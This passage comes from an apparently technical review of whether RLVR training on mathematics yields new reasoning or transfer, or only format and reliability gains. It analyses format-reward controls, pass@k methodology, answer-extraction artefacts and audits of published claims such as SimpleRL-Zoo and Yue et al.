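Mao and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which are saved copies from different stages of its training. They found three patterns:

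- Early in pretraining, neither correct-answer rewards nor random ones helped, with average gains of about half a point.
- At the end of pretraining, correct-answer rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by only 4.3.
- After 5 billion further tokens of training on more selective data, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

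At the end of pretraining, the control share was about 5%, so the model needed something that the correct-answer reward supplied. That could have been information about arithmetic or just how to write the requested answer line, since coin-flip rewards do not teach the format either.

One random-reward run is not enough for a control, because results vary widely between runs and checkpoints. Of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average gain, four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the others did far worse. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

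Two further experiments tested why some checkpoints respond. In the first, Mao and colleagues trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same stored answers and random rewards, 16 times each. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5 when both were trained on answers the earlier one had written. They gained 2.9 and 13.7 points when trained on the later checkpoint's answers. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain the difference between them.

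The second experiment replaced the mathematics questions used in training with strings of random tokens, each placed after an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the number after four hash marks. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised a later checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When random tokens replaced the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

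In its best runs, the model improved greatly without training on any mathematics problems or receiving any signal about which answers were right. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have learned a more reliable way to generate answers it could already produce. A large gain on arithmetic therefore does not show that the training problems taught any arithmetic.

### What a format reward left over

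Two 2025 studies trained models on the answer format alone to test whether format explained their gains, and both found that it did not explain all of them.

The first paper is another with disputed base scores. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The base model could already do every step except the last, a cube root. In the control runs, they rewarded any response from which the checking program could extract an answer. The average in the table covers six mathematics benchmarks.

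| Training | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1,209 problems, correct-answer reward | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| 1,209 problems, format reward | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| One problem, correct-answer reward | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| One problem, format reward | 65.4% | 29.2% |

With the single problem, the control reproduced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and 67% of the average gain. Correct-answer rewards added another 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on average. Both models boxed a similar share of their answers, so boxing probably doesn't explain these extra points. The evidence for this is weaker with the 1,209 problems, because the model trained with correct-answer rewards boxed 100% of its MATH500 answers and the control boxed 94%.

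Other weak training took the model to about the same level as the format reward. It reached 65.4% after practice on the cube root alone, and 67.8% after training on the 1,209 problems with 90% of the answers replaced with wrong ones. Twenty steps that only encouraged more varied text took it to 63.4%. So almost any training brought the model to roughly 65%, and only the last several points depended on the quality of the training signal.

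Rescoring puts the format share of the gain here at about zero, even though a format reward alone produced 80% of the gain. Wang and colleagues had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each MATH500 response contained the correct answer, whether or not the answer was in a box. During the one-problem training, the scores from QwQ-32B rose from 35.8% to 74.6%, while those from the harness rose from 36.0% to 74.0%.

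The two results are compatible because the untrained model often failed to reach an answer. About 40% of its MATH500 outputs ended in repetition. A format reward can teach a model to stop repeating itself and finish, which produces new correct answers. No extractor could have found these in the old outputs because they weren't there. Rescoring the old outputs therefore can't replace a control run, especially when the base model leaves many answers unfinished.

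Another strong control was to include a worked example in the prompt. Wang and colleagues showed the untrained models the sail problem with a solution the model had written itself. This raised the MATH500 score of the 1.5B model from 36.0% to 59.0% and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4%. The 7B model's score was within 4 points of the 79.2% it reached after training on the same problem.

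The paper also claims transfer, but without a format-only control. After training on one mathematics problem, the best 1.5B model's score rose from 48.0% to 55.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, and from 30.2% to 33.4% on ARC-Challenge. Training on the 1,209 problems lowered the ARC-Easy score to 42.2%. The format-trained models already existed, so it would have taken little extra work to test them on ARC and see whether a box reward gave the same rise. The ARC-Challenge gain is also less than twice its standard error, which is about 1.9 points if we treat the two scores as independent.

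The second study, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), introduced RENT, which trains models to be more confident. RENT uses no answer key and gives a higher reward when the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. The study compared RENT with a format reward on six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. The table averages the study's published scores over the six models.

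| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Confidence reward | Control share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3% | 79.0% | 80.7% | 30% |
| MATH500 | 58.9% | 60.7% | 63.8% | 38% |
| AMC | 31.5% | 34.7% | 38.6% | 45% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.2% | 9.7% | 12.8% | 44% |
| GPQA | 23.5% | 29.1% | 31.9% | 66% |

The control share was highest on GPQA, the only multiple-choice benchmark here and the only one outside mathematics. Before training, five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, two of them only slightly, so the harness was probably failing to extract some answers. The format reward brought all but one above 25%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 22.5% to 34.0% with the format reward and to 40.0% with the confidence reward.

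These GPQA results suggest that the control matters most on the kind of test that transfer claims usually rely on. However, they do not measure transfer from mathematics, because Prabhudesai and colleagues trained each model on the test questions, without the answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a run with random rewards also produced five scores within half a point of those from the format reward. Both controls averaged 52.8%, up from 50.2% before training, while the confidence reward averaged 57.7%. Almost half of the 4.9-point gap between the confidence reward and the controls came from AIME, which has 30 questions. The confidence reward clearly had an effect that the controls did not, but making a model more confident may mainly make it give its usual answer more consistently.

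### Changing the format and keeping the content

The opposite experiment keeps the reward for correct answers and changes the format requirement. Chang and colleagues did this with GSM8K training, where the original reward required a correct number after four hash marks. They measured the effect as

attenuation = 1 − gain after the change / original gain.

| Change to the training | Model | Original gain | Gain after the change | Attenuation |
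|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hash marks required | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.7 points | 7.3 points | 88% |
| No hash marks required | SmolLM2-1.7B | 31.2 points | −0.8 points | 102% |
| Box required instead | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.1 points | 6.9 points | 90% |
| Box required instead | SmolLM2-1.7B | 29.6 points | 30.6 points | −3% |

They scored each run by the same rule that its reward used. So in the first two rows, nearly all of the gain disappeared when neither training nor the test required hash marks.

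The last two rows show why the same format can matter for one model and not for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B already tended to box its answers, so training with boxes could teach it little about format, and the runs with hash marks and boxes ended at similar scores. SmolLM2 initially wrote few readable answers in either format and gained about 30 points from learning whichever one the reward required. A developer could make the measured gain from training Qwen ten times as large just by choosing an unfamiliar format.

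Chang and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a format while its answers get worse. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on 7,377 worked solutions that ended with hash marks, and another on the same solutions with boxes instead. For each copy, they measured accuracy on prompts that specified hash marks minus accuracy on prompts that specified a box. The difference was −55.9 points before training. After training, it was +53.5 for the copy trained on hash marks and −55.4 for the copy trained on boxes.

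Lenient accuracy fell from about 70% to about 55% in both cases. But the first copy must have scored at least 53.5% when asked to put its answer after hash marks, because its score when asked for boxed answers can't be below zero. A harness that counted only answers after hash marks could have measured a large improvement in a model that had become less accurate.

### When the learned format overrides the request

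A model trained to box its answers may keep boxing them when the prompt asks for another format. To test this, Chang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to box its GSM8K answers and another to put them after hash marks, then tested each copy with prompts for both formats. They repeated this with five random seeds.

Before training, when asked to put its answer after hash marks, the model did so in 95.45% of its responses. Box training lowered this rate by 35.3, 69.8, 35.9 and 74.4 points in four seeds and raised it by 2.5 points in the fifth. In the four runs where the rate fell, almost every response without an answer after hash marks had one in a box. Two other wordings of the request, tested on 300 questions, gave the same pattern in all five seeds.

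Training format barely affected the answers themselves, as measured by Math-Verify, which searches the whole response. This was true whichever format the prompt requested. In one MATH500 test that asked for hash marks, box training lowered the strict score by 10.4 points, while the Math-Verify score rose by 0.8, which is within the noise.

A model trained to box its answers can score below its base model when an out-of-domain evaluation requires another format, even if its answers are no worse. An auditor can check for this by asking both models for a format that the training did not use and counting how often each complies.

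The conflict doesn't always occur. OLMo-2 already followed requests for JSON and XML more than 97% of the time, and training it on one rather than the other changed compliance by less than one percentage point.

### Strengthening format features without training

Du and colleagues tried to reproduce a training gain without training the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a recognizable kind of text. They built one set of features from the activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and copies of it saved during reinforcement learning on mathematics, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout training.

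Training most strengthened the features that responded to arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. It weakened those that responded to connecting words and to the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening took place in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity while it answered questions.

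| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Outputs with the answer tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Untrained, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The added features reproduced the whole strict gain in this test, although the paper's abstract gives the share as about 80%. Random features did not have the same effect. The evidence is limited because the 95% intervals for the two higher strict scores run from about 12% to 27%, and the table shows the best of four strengths. At twice that strength, strict accuracy fell to zero. The features also came partly from the trained model, so this tests what the training changed rather than what the model could have learned from format alone.

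The same format effect appeared across datasets. A model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points on MATH500 under strict scoring but only 3 under lenient scoring.

But besides the rise in lenient accuracy after much longer training, Du and colleagues found another sign of change beyond format, a set of features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing these from a trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of format features changed it by less than a point. Adding the arithmetic features to an untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had gained, so most of the arithmetic improvement, unlike the format features, could not be switched on from outside.

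Removing the arithmetic features had almost no effect on MMLU or ARC-Challenge scores. At least for this small model, this is evidence against the idea that mathematics training improves science or law answers by strengthening those features.

Finally, Du and colleagues tested whether training had given a model solutions it could not produce before. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

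| Sampled answers per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 91% | 100% |

The untrained model solved all 29 problems at least once, which means training only made correct answers to them more likely. GSM8K is easy for a model specialized in mathematics, so this result may not hold for harder problems.

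## Testing whether what remains is new reasoning

A gain that remains after rescoring, like the roughly 10 points for the 32B model trained with DAPO, means the trained model gives more correct answers. But training may only have made it more reliable on questions the base model could already answer some of the time, so the gain doesn't show that the model can solve anything new.

To call the gain new reasoning, an auditor needs evidence that the base model could not have produced the same solutions. Researchers look for this evidence by running the base model on each question repeatedly, often hundreds of times.

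### Giving the base model more attempts

If a model answers a question correctly on a share p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators sample n answers to each question, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. They then estimate

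pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With ten answers, two of them correct, there are 252 ways to choose five, and 56 of these contain no correct answer. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the measured success rate of 20% into the first formula would give 67%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

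Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, turned this measure into a test for new reasoning. Du and colleagues' 64-sample experiment also used this test on a small scale. The auditor compares the base and trained models as k increases. If the base model catches up, it could already find those solutions, only less often. If the trained model stays ahead at every k that is practical to test, new reasoning becomes a more likely explanation.

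Allowing many attempts at each problem also removes much of any gain that comes from formatting. A base model that boxes one answer in ten will almost certainly box some answers in 100 attempts. So when the gap between the base and trained models closes, the auditor can't tell from pass@k alone whether training improved reliability or formatting, and still has to rescore the outputs.

Whether a gain counts as better reliability or new ability depends partly on the sampling budget. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the proof in about one attempt in a million. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the proof in 36% of attempts. It hasn't learned any new kind of step, but before training, no practical amount of sampling would have produced the proof.

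### Why guessing spoils the test on multiple choice

Most transfer claims rest on multiple-choice tests, where pass@k is close to useless. A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@k of 1 − (3/4)ᵏ. The table shows how quickly pass@k rises from guessing alone for different numbers of possible answers. The last column applies to AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

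| Attempts, k | 4 answers | 10 answers | 30 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 90% | 57% | 24% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 99% | 81% | 42% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Guessing can even reverse the comparison. Suppose a trained model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and repeats the same wrong answer every time it is asked one of the other questions. Its pass@k is 60% for every k. A base model that knows nothing and guesses at random reaches about 99% with 16 attempts, so it would seem able to solve more of the questions.

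The problem also affects free-form questions with few plausible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. The base model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each.

One remedy is to remove the options, let the model write its answer, and have a judge compare it with the reference answer. This doesn't work for questions that depend on their options, such as "Which of these is not a mammal?", and the judge has to be very accurate. If it wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, a model that never solves a problem has a 92% chance of getting credit at least once in 256 attempts. Programming problems are safer, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests.

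Using a smaller k also helps. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values from 2 to 32, because with more attempts, flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer. But for multiple-choice questions with four options, even eight attempts are too many.

Dragoi and colleagues instead use Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 256, values of τ below 1% receive 92% of the weight, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds.

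Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on five kinds of mathematics problem with each of two reinforcement learning methods, then tested on variations outside the training distribution. The table gives averages for the starting model and for each method.

| Model | Pass@1 | Solved on at least 20% of attempts | Solved on at least 80% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
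| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov, which encourages more varied answers | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

On the probability problems, the starting model beat the trained ones when given thousands of attempts, but its lead disappeared once a problem counted only if the model solved it on at least 2.5% of attempts.

A high threshold has the opposite fault of measuring reliability again. If the threshold were 20%, a question that went from 10% to 90% success would count as newly solved, although the base model could already solve it. The threshold should be just above what guessing would achieve. On a four-option question, an auditor could sample 100 answers, shuffling the options each time, and credit the base model if more than 35 are right. A model that guessed would pass on about 1% of questions.

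### The dispute over whether training adds anything

Yue and colleagues ran the test on many released models, including SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and DAPO. They gave each base model and its trained version the same prompt, with no worked examples, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models were ahead on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar in programming and in visual problems, from which they had removed the multiple-choice questions.

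They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on other problems from that set and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

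Single-attempt accuracy on Omni-MATH nearly tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve given multiple attempts fell by 5 points. MATH500, which Yue and colleagues treat as out-of-domain, is also mathematics. The base model solved all but 19 of its 500 questions at least once in 256 attempts, which leaves almost no room to detect a new ability.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems whose answers a model could guess without any working, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.

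Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every k. Their paper was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS 2025, and its conclusion has drawn several kinds of reply.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that pass@k credits correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8B language model checked the reasoning in each solution several times. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its DAPO-trained version on pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at up to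 1,024 attempts.

The judge's errors could have affected this result in either direction. If a base model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning 100 times and the judge wrongly approves 2% of such solutions, the problem has an 87% chance of counting as solved. Such errors would raise the base model's score, making the remaining gap more impressive. But a judge biased toward long, tidy solutions would raise the trained model's score. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judgments by hand, but that doesn't rule out such a bias.

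Wen and colleagues also prove that, if correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does, rewarding correct answers makes correct reasoning more common on the training questions. The model may already have been capable of that reasoning, so the increase could reflect greater reliability rather than new reasoning. The proof also does not cover other subjects. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the DAPO model showed no improvement. They suggest that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers did not prepare it for these questions.

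Another objection is that most of these models were trained too briefly and on too few subjects. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL, a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, reported new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also losses in pass@k.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

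Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable. A few of the newly solvable problems may be luck, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which updating the model only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

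By late 2026, the two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models mostly improve on easy problems because training leaves their internal representations largely unchanged. Learning from hard problems can extend what a model solves, but the model forgets how to solve some easy ones. Pass@k can therefore rise on out-of-domain tests, where there is little forgetting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) takes the opposite side and concludes that training changes which outputs a model favours, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

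Ordinary RLVR clearly makes models produce their existing solutions more often, and there is decent evidence that it can add a few new ones. Researchers don't yet know how many it would add with far more training, and experiments on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters are weak evidence about frontier models.

### Following each question through training

A pass@k average doesn't show which questions a model gained or lost. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the questions that the base model solved but the trained model no longer does. Li, Liu and colleagues tracked individual questions this way in *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026). They call a question reachable if at least one of a fixed number of samples is correct, and they compare reachability with deployed accuracy, the score from the model's normal single answer.

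The four main comparisons tested two trained models, DAPO-32B and SimpleRL-Zero, on GSM8K and another mathematics set, DART-Math. Each used 300 questions and 200 samples per question. Between 11 and 68 questions per comparison went from wrong to right, and the base model had already reached the correct answer to each within its 200 samples. Another 6 to 24 went from right to wrong.

| On DART-Math | Deployed accuracy, base → trained | Reachable questions, base → trained |
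|---|---|---|
| DAPO-32B | 55.0% → 69.7% | 96.0% → 82.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 68.3% → 80.3% | 94.0% → 93.3% |

DAPO's deployed accuracy rose by 14.7 points, while its reachable share fell by 13.3 points. On a subset of 150 questions, doubling the number of samples to 400 did not make the lost questions reachable again. Training mostly helped with questions that the base model already solved fairly often when sampled. Of the questions it missed in deployment but solved on more than 35% of samples, 85% to 92% became correct after training.

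The finding that every newly solved question was already reachable is weakened by how easy the test was. On DART-Math, the base models had reached 94% to 96% of the 300 questions, so only 12 to 18 could have counted as new. A harder test would have given new reasoning more chance to appear. The fall in DAPO's reachable share doesn't have this weakness.

Part of the gain also depended on the prompt. Li and colleagues took the questions that a base model could solve but had answered wrongly, and counted how many the trained model got right with its own prompt and with the base model's prompt.

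| Test | Questions | Correct with the trained model's prompt | Correct with the base model's prompt | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 125 | 46.4% | 19.2% | 41% |
| DART-Math | 85 | 28.2% | 14.1% | 50% |

So at least half of these new correct answers disappeared when both models used the same prompt. The answers that disappeared weren't necessarily all format gains, because a familiar prompt can also change how a model works through a problem.

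Other kinds of training did widen the reachable set. In one family of OLMo models, RLVR on mathematics lowered the share of DART-Math questions reachable in 64 samples from 74.0% to 60.7%, while training on example solutions raised it to 82.0%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that curriculum training can widen the reachable set. But Li and colleagues point out that when a curriculum includes a teacher's solutions, the new ability may come from the teacher.

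### A transfer test in physics

Li and colleagues made all their comparisons in mathematics. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) tested 20 released models on physics as well. All had trained on competition mathematics, and for nearly every model whose developers describe the training mix, physics made up at most about 1% of the reinforcement learning data. The models they started from, called base models here, already reasoned at length. Each released model and its base model answered 300 free-form physics problems eight times.

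Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing comes from completing more answers within the token limit, and reliability comes from getting a larger share of completed answers right. Reach covers problems that the base model seemingly could not solve. A problem qualifies only if the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong.

A model can fail all eight attempts through bad luck, which happens two thirds of the time if its success rate is 5%. Yang therefore subtracts the reverse case, where the trained model failed all eight attempts and the base model succeeded. Suppose the base model fails all eight attempts on 30 of 300 problems, and the trained model solves these on 10% of attempts. If the trained model fails all eight attempts on 20 other problems, and the base model solves those on 10% of attempts, reach is (30 × 0.1 − 20 × 0.1)/300, or 0.3 points.

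At the token limits used in training, the average physics gains were as follows.

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose base model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| 16 whose base model nearly always finished | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |
| All 20 | +1.7 points | +2.6 points |

Reach averaged 0.3 points across the 20 models, and no model exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets that Yang used. At tighter limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 71% of the change in physics scores. Giving the base models more tokens could often replace the training. On problems where the trained models did better at the 4,000-token limit, they scored 68% and the base models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80% on the same problems.

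The reliability gain is good evidence that mathematics training can transfer to physics. It was positive for all 16 models whose base model usually finished its answers, and it stayed positive when Yang counted only problems that both the base and trained models finished. However, some of the gain still came from format. In a sample of 40 problems where the trained model was right more often, 12 of the differences were due to the form of the answer or the grading. A more tolerant judge reduced the gain by about 8% on average.

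For the other 28 problems, a language model identified 26 steps that determined whether a solution was right or wrong. In another reading, all 26 appeared in the base model's samples. For 17 of them, the base model had written the step in a wrong solution but did not carry it through.

Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. For 121 of them, Yang sampled the base model 56 more times, and it solved 87. When both models answered again, another 22 were no longer solved by the trained model alone. In 9 more, the answers differed only in form. The other 3 were real differences in physics. Yang read the remaining 23 problems without further sampling and found 2 more real differences, for a total of 5 out of 144, or 3.5%.

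ProRL v2, which was trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science, accounted for two of those five. But across the 16 models with published training lengths, training length was barely correlated with solving new problems (0.13).

The strict definition of reach matters most for models like this one. Problems that the base model never solved but sometimes failed to finish accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain, and Yang counts these under finishing and reliability. If they counted as reach instead, ProRL v2's reach would rise to 6.7 points at its training limit, though no other model's would exceed 2 points.

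The choice of problems also limited the reach the main test could find, because Yang kept only problems that another 8B model could sometimes solve. A harder set of 671 problems without that filter gave similar results, with reach between −0.6 and 1.8 points. Larger models showed slightly more reach on the main set, but most of the 32B model's 1.3 points disappeared with a more lenient judge.

### Gains that do not need written reasoning

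Even a real gain in correct answers may not come from the reasoning the model writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B by RLVR on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. They cut its written reasoning short at different points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the answer is just as likely after the first few words as after the whole text, the rest of the reasoning has little effect on the answer.

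By this measure, the written reasoning became less important on 19 of the 40 tasks during training. On 18 tasks, it had almost no effect on the answer by the end of training. In a separate check, another model tried to work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. Training made the reasoning less useful for this on 17 tasks.

Yu and colleagues then trained new copies of the model to answer without written reasoning. On tasks where the original model's reasoning had scored low on both checks, these copies did about as well as models trained with written reasoning, averaging 5.3 points higher. On the other tasks, the models trained with written reasoning scored 18 points higher. The written steps therefore mattered for some skills, such as solving geometry problems that need intermediate calculations, but hardly at all for others, such as rearranging a matrix.

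These were small models tested on the same kinds of task they had trained on, so the proportions may not hold for transfer. But a developer could easily adapt the control by training two copies of a model on mathematics, one with written working and one without, and testing both on law. If they improved equally, the written reasoning would not have caused the transfer. The models might still have become better at working out answers internally, but longer or more careful explanations in their outputs would not be evidence of that.

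## Checking published transfer claims one by one

Few developers publish the outputs behind a transfer claim, so an auditor usually has to work from the paper. The paper should report what the developers trained and tested, how large the gain was, how the harness read the answers, and whether the base model had an equal chance to score well. If one of these is missing, the auditor can often tell from the published scores how much the claim depends on it.

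### SimpleRL-Zoo on MMLU

In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with RLVR and tested them on MMLU, its science and mathematics subset MMLU-STEM, and GPQA-Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA questions. They interpreted the gains as a sign of generalization. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score rose from 38.6% to 47.0%, the 8.4-point gain mentioned earlier.

On outputs from the same released models, Lyu measured everything from gains far above that figure to clear losses, depending on the extractor.

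None of these readings can show how much of the published gain came from answer format and how much from better reasoning, because Lyu did not reproduce the original evaluation. Zeng and colleagues used their own prompt and sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, while Lyu used two other prompts and a temperature of zero. Random sampling can lower a base model's score more than a trained model's, so part of the published gain may come from the trained model answering more reliably, which Lyu's setup would mostly miss.

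It is also unclear how answers were extracted, because the project's repository has no MMLU script. Zeng and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-Math's code, so format should account for a smaller share of the gain than Lyu's pooled 82%. But that code uses different rules for different benchmarks, and without the script an auditor can't check which rules were used for MMLU.

The published scores could differ even if training brought no improvement. Suppose the base and trained models each answered 70% of the MMLU questions correctly, and the script recognized 55% of the base model's correct answers and 67% of the trained model's. The scores would be 38.5% and 46.9%. If the script instead recognized every correct answer, the whole gain would be real. An auditor could narrow the range between these two cases by comparing the base model's published 38.6% with its score under likelihood scoring. A likelihood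 score near 70% would mean that the base model could identify far more correct answers than its published score reflects.

### Four kinds of training, one rise in mathematics

A second type of claim is that almost any training improves mathematics. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, using 5,000 problems from each and the same reinforcement learning settings. The logic problems are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives percentage accuracy at the first and last training steps.

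| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning is highly transferable, while logic and puzzle skills mostly need their own data. They suggest that pretraining gave the model a lot of mathematics, which any of the four kinds of training can activate.

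The other three runs can serve as controls for the mathematics run. On MATH500, puzzle training produced 71% of the gain that mathematics training did, science training 81%, and logic training 94%. So most of the gain did not require training on mathematics problems. Transferred reasoning could explain this, but so could the model learning to finish its work and put its answer where the harness can extract it.

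Format learning would also produce a difference like the one between the columns, because it raises scores most where the model can already solve the most problems. For example, a model might be able to solve 65% of the MATH500 problems, 32% of the logic problems and 5% of the puzzles. If training only raises the share of correct answers that the harness recognizes from 60% to 95%, the model's scores rise from 39% to 62% on MATH500, from 19% to 30% on logic and from 3% to 5% on the puzzles. These scores are close to the results of mathematics training in the first row. I chose the percentages to fit those results, so the example is not evidence that this happened, but it shows that small gains on logic and puzzles do not count against a format explanation.

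The GPQA scores are the clearest sign that the harness was not extracting answers correctly. The starting scores of 8% to 11% are far below the chance level of 25%. Unless the model systematically preferred wrong options, the harness found an answer in at most 43% of the outputs. After mathematics training the score was 19.6%, still below chance, so the 9-point rise is not evidence that the model got better at science.

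The format of the training questions may explain which run helped most. For science, Yang and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions, which is also GPQA's format. When they trained the science model further on mathematics, its GPQA score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, almost exactly chance. Further training on logic or puzzles lowered the score by less than a point. They interpret the fall after mathematics training as interference with scientific reasoning, but the model may instead have stopped giving option letters after thousands of problems with numerical answers. Comparing the extraction rate before and after the second round of training would show which explanation is right.

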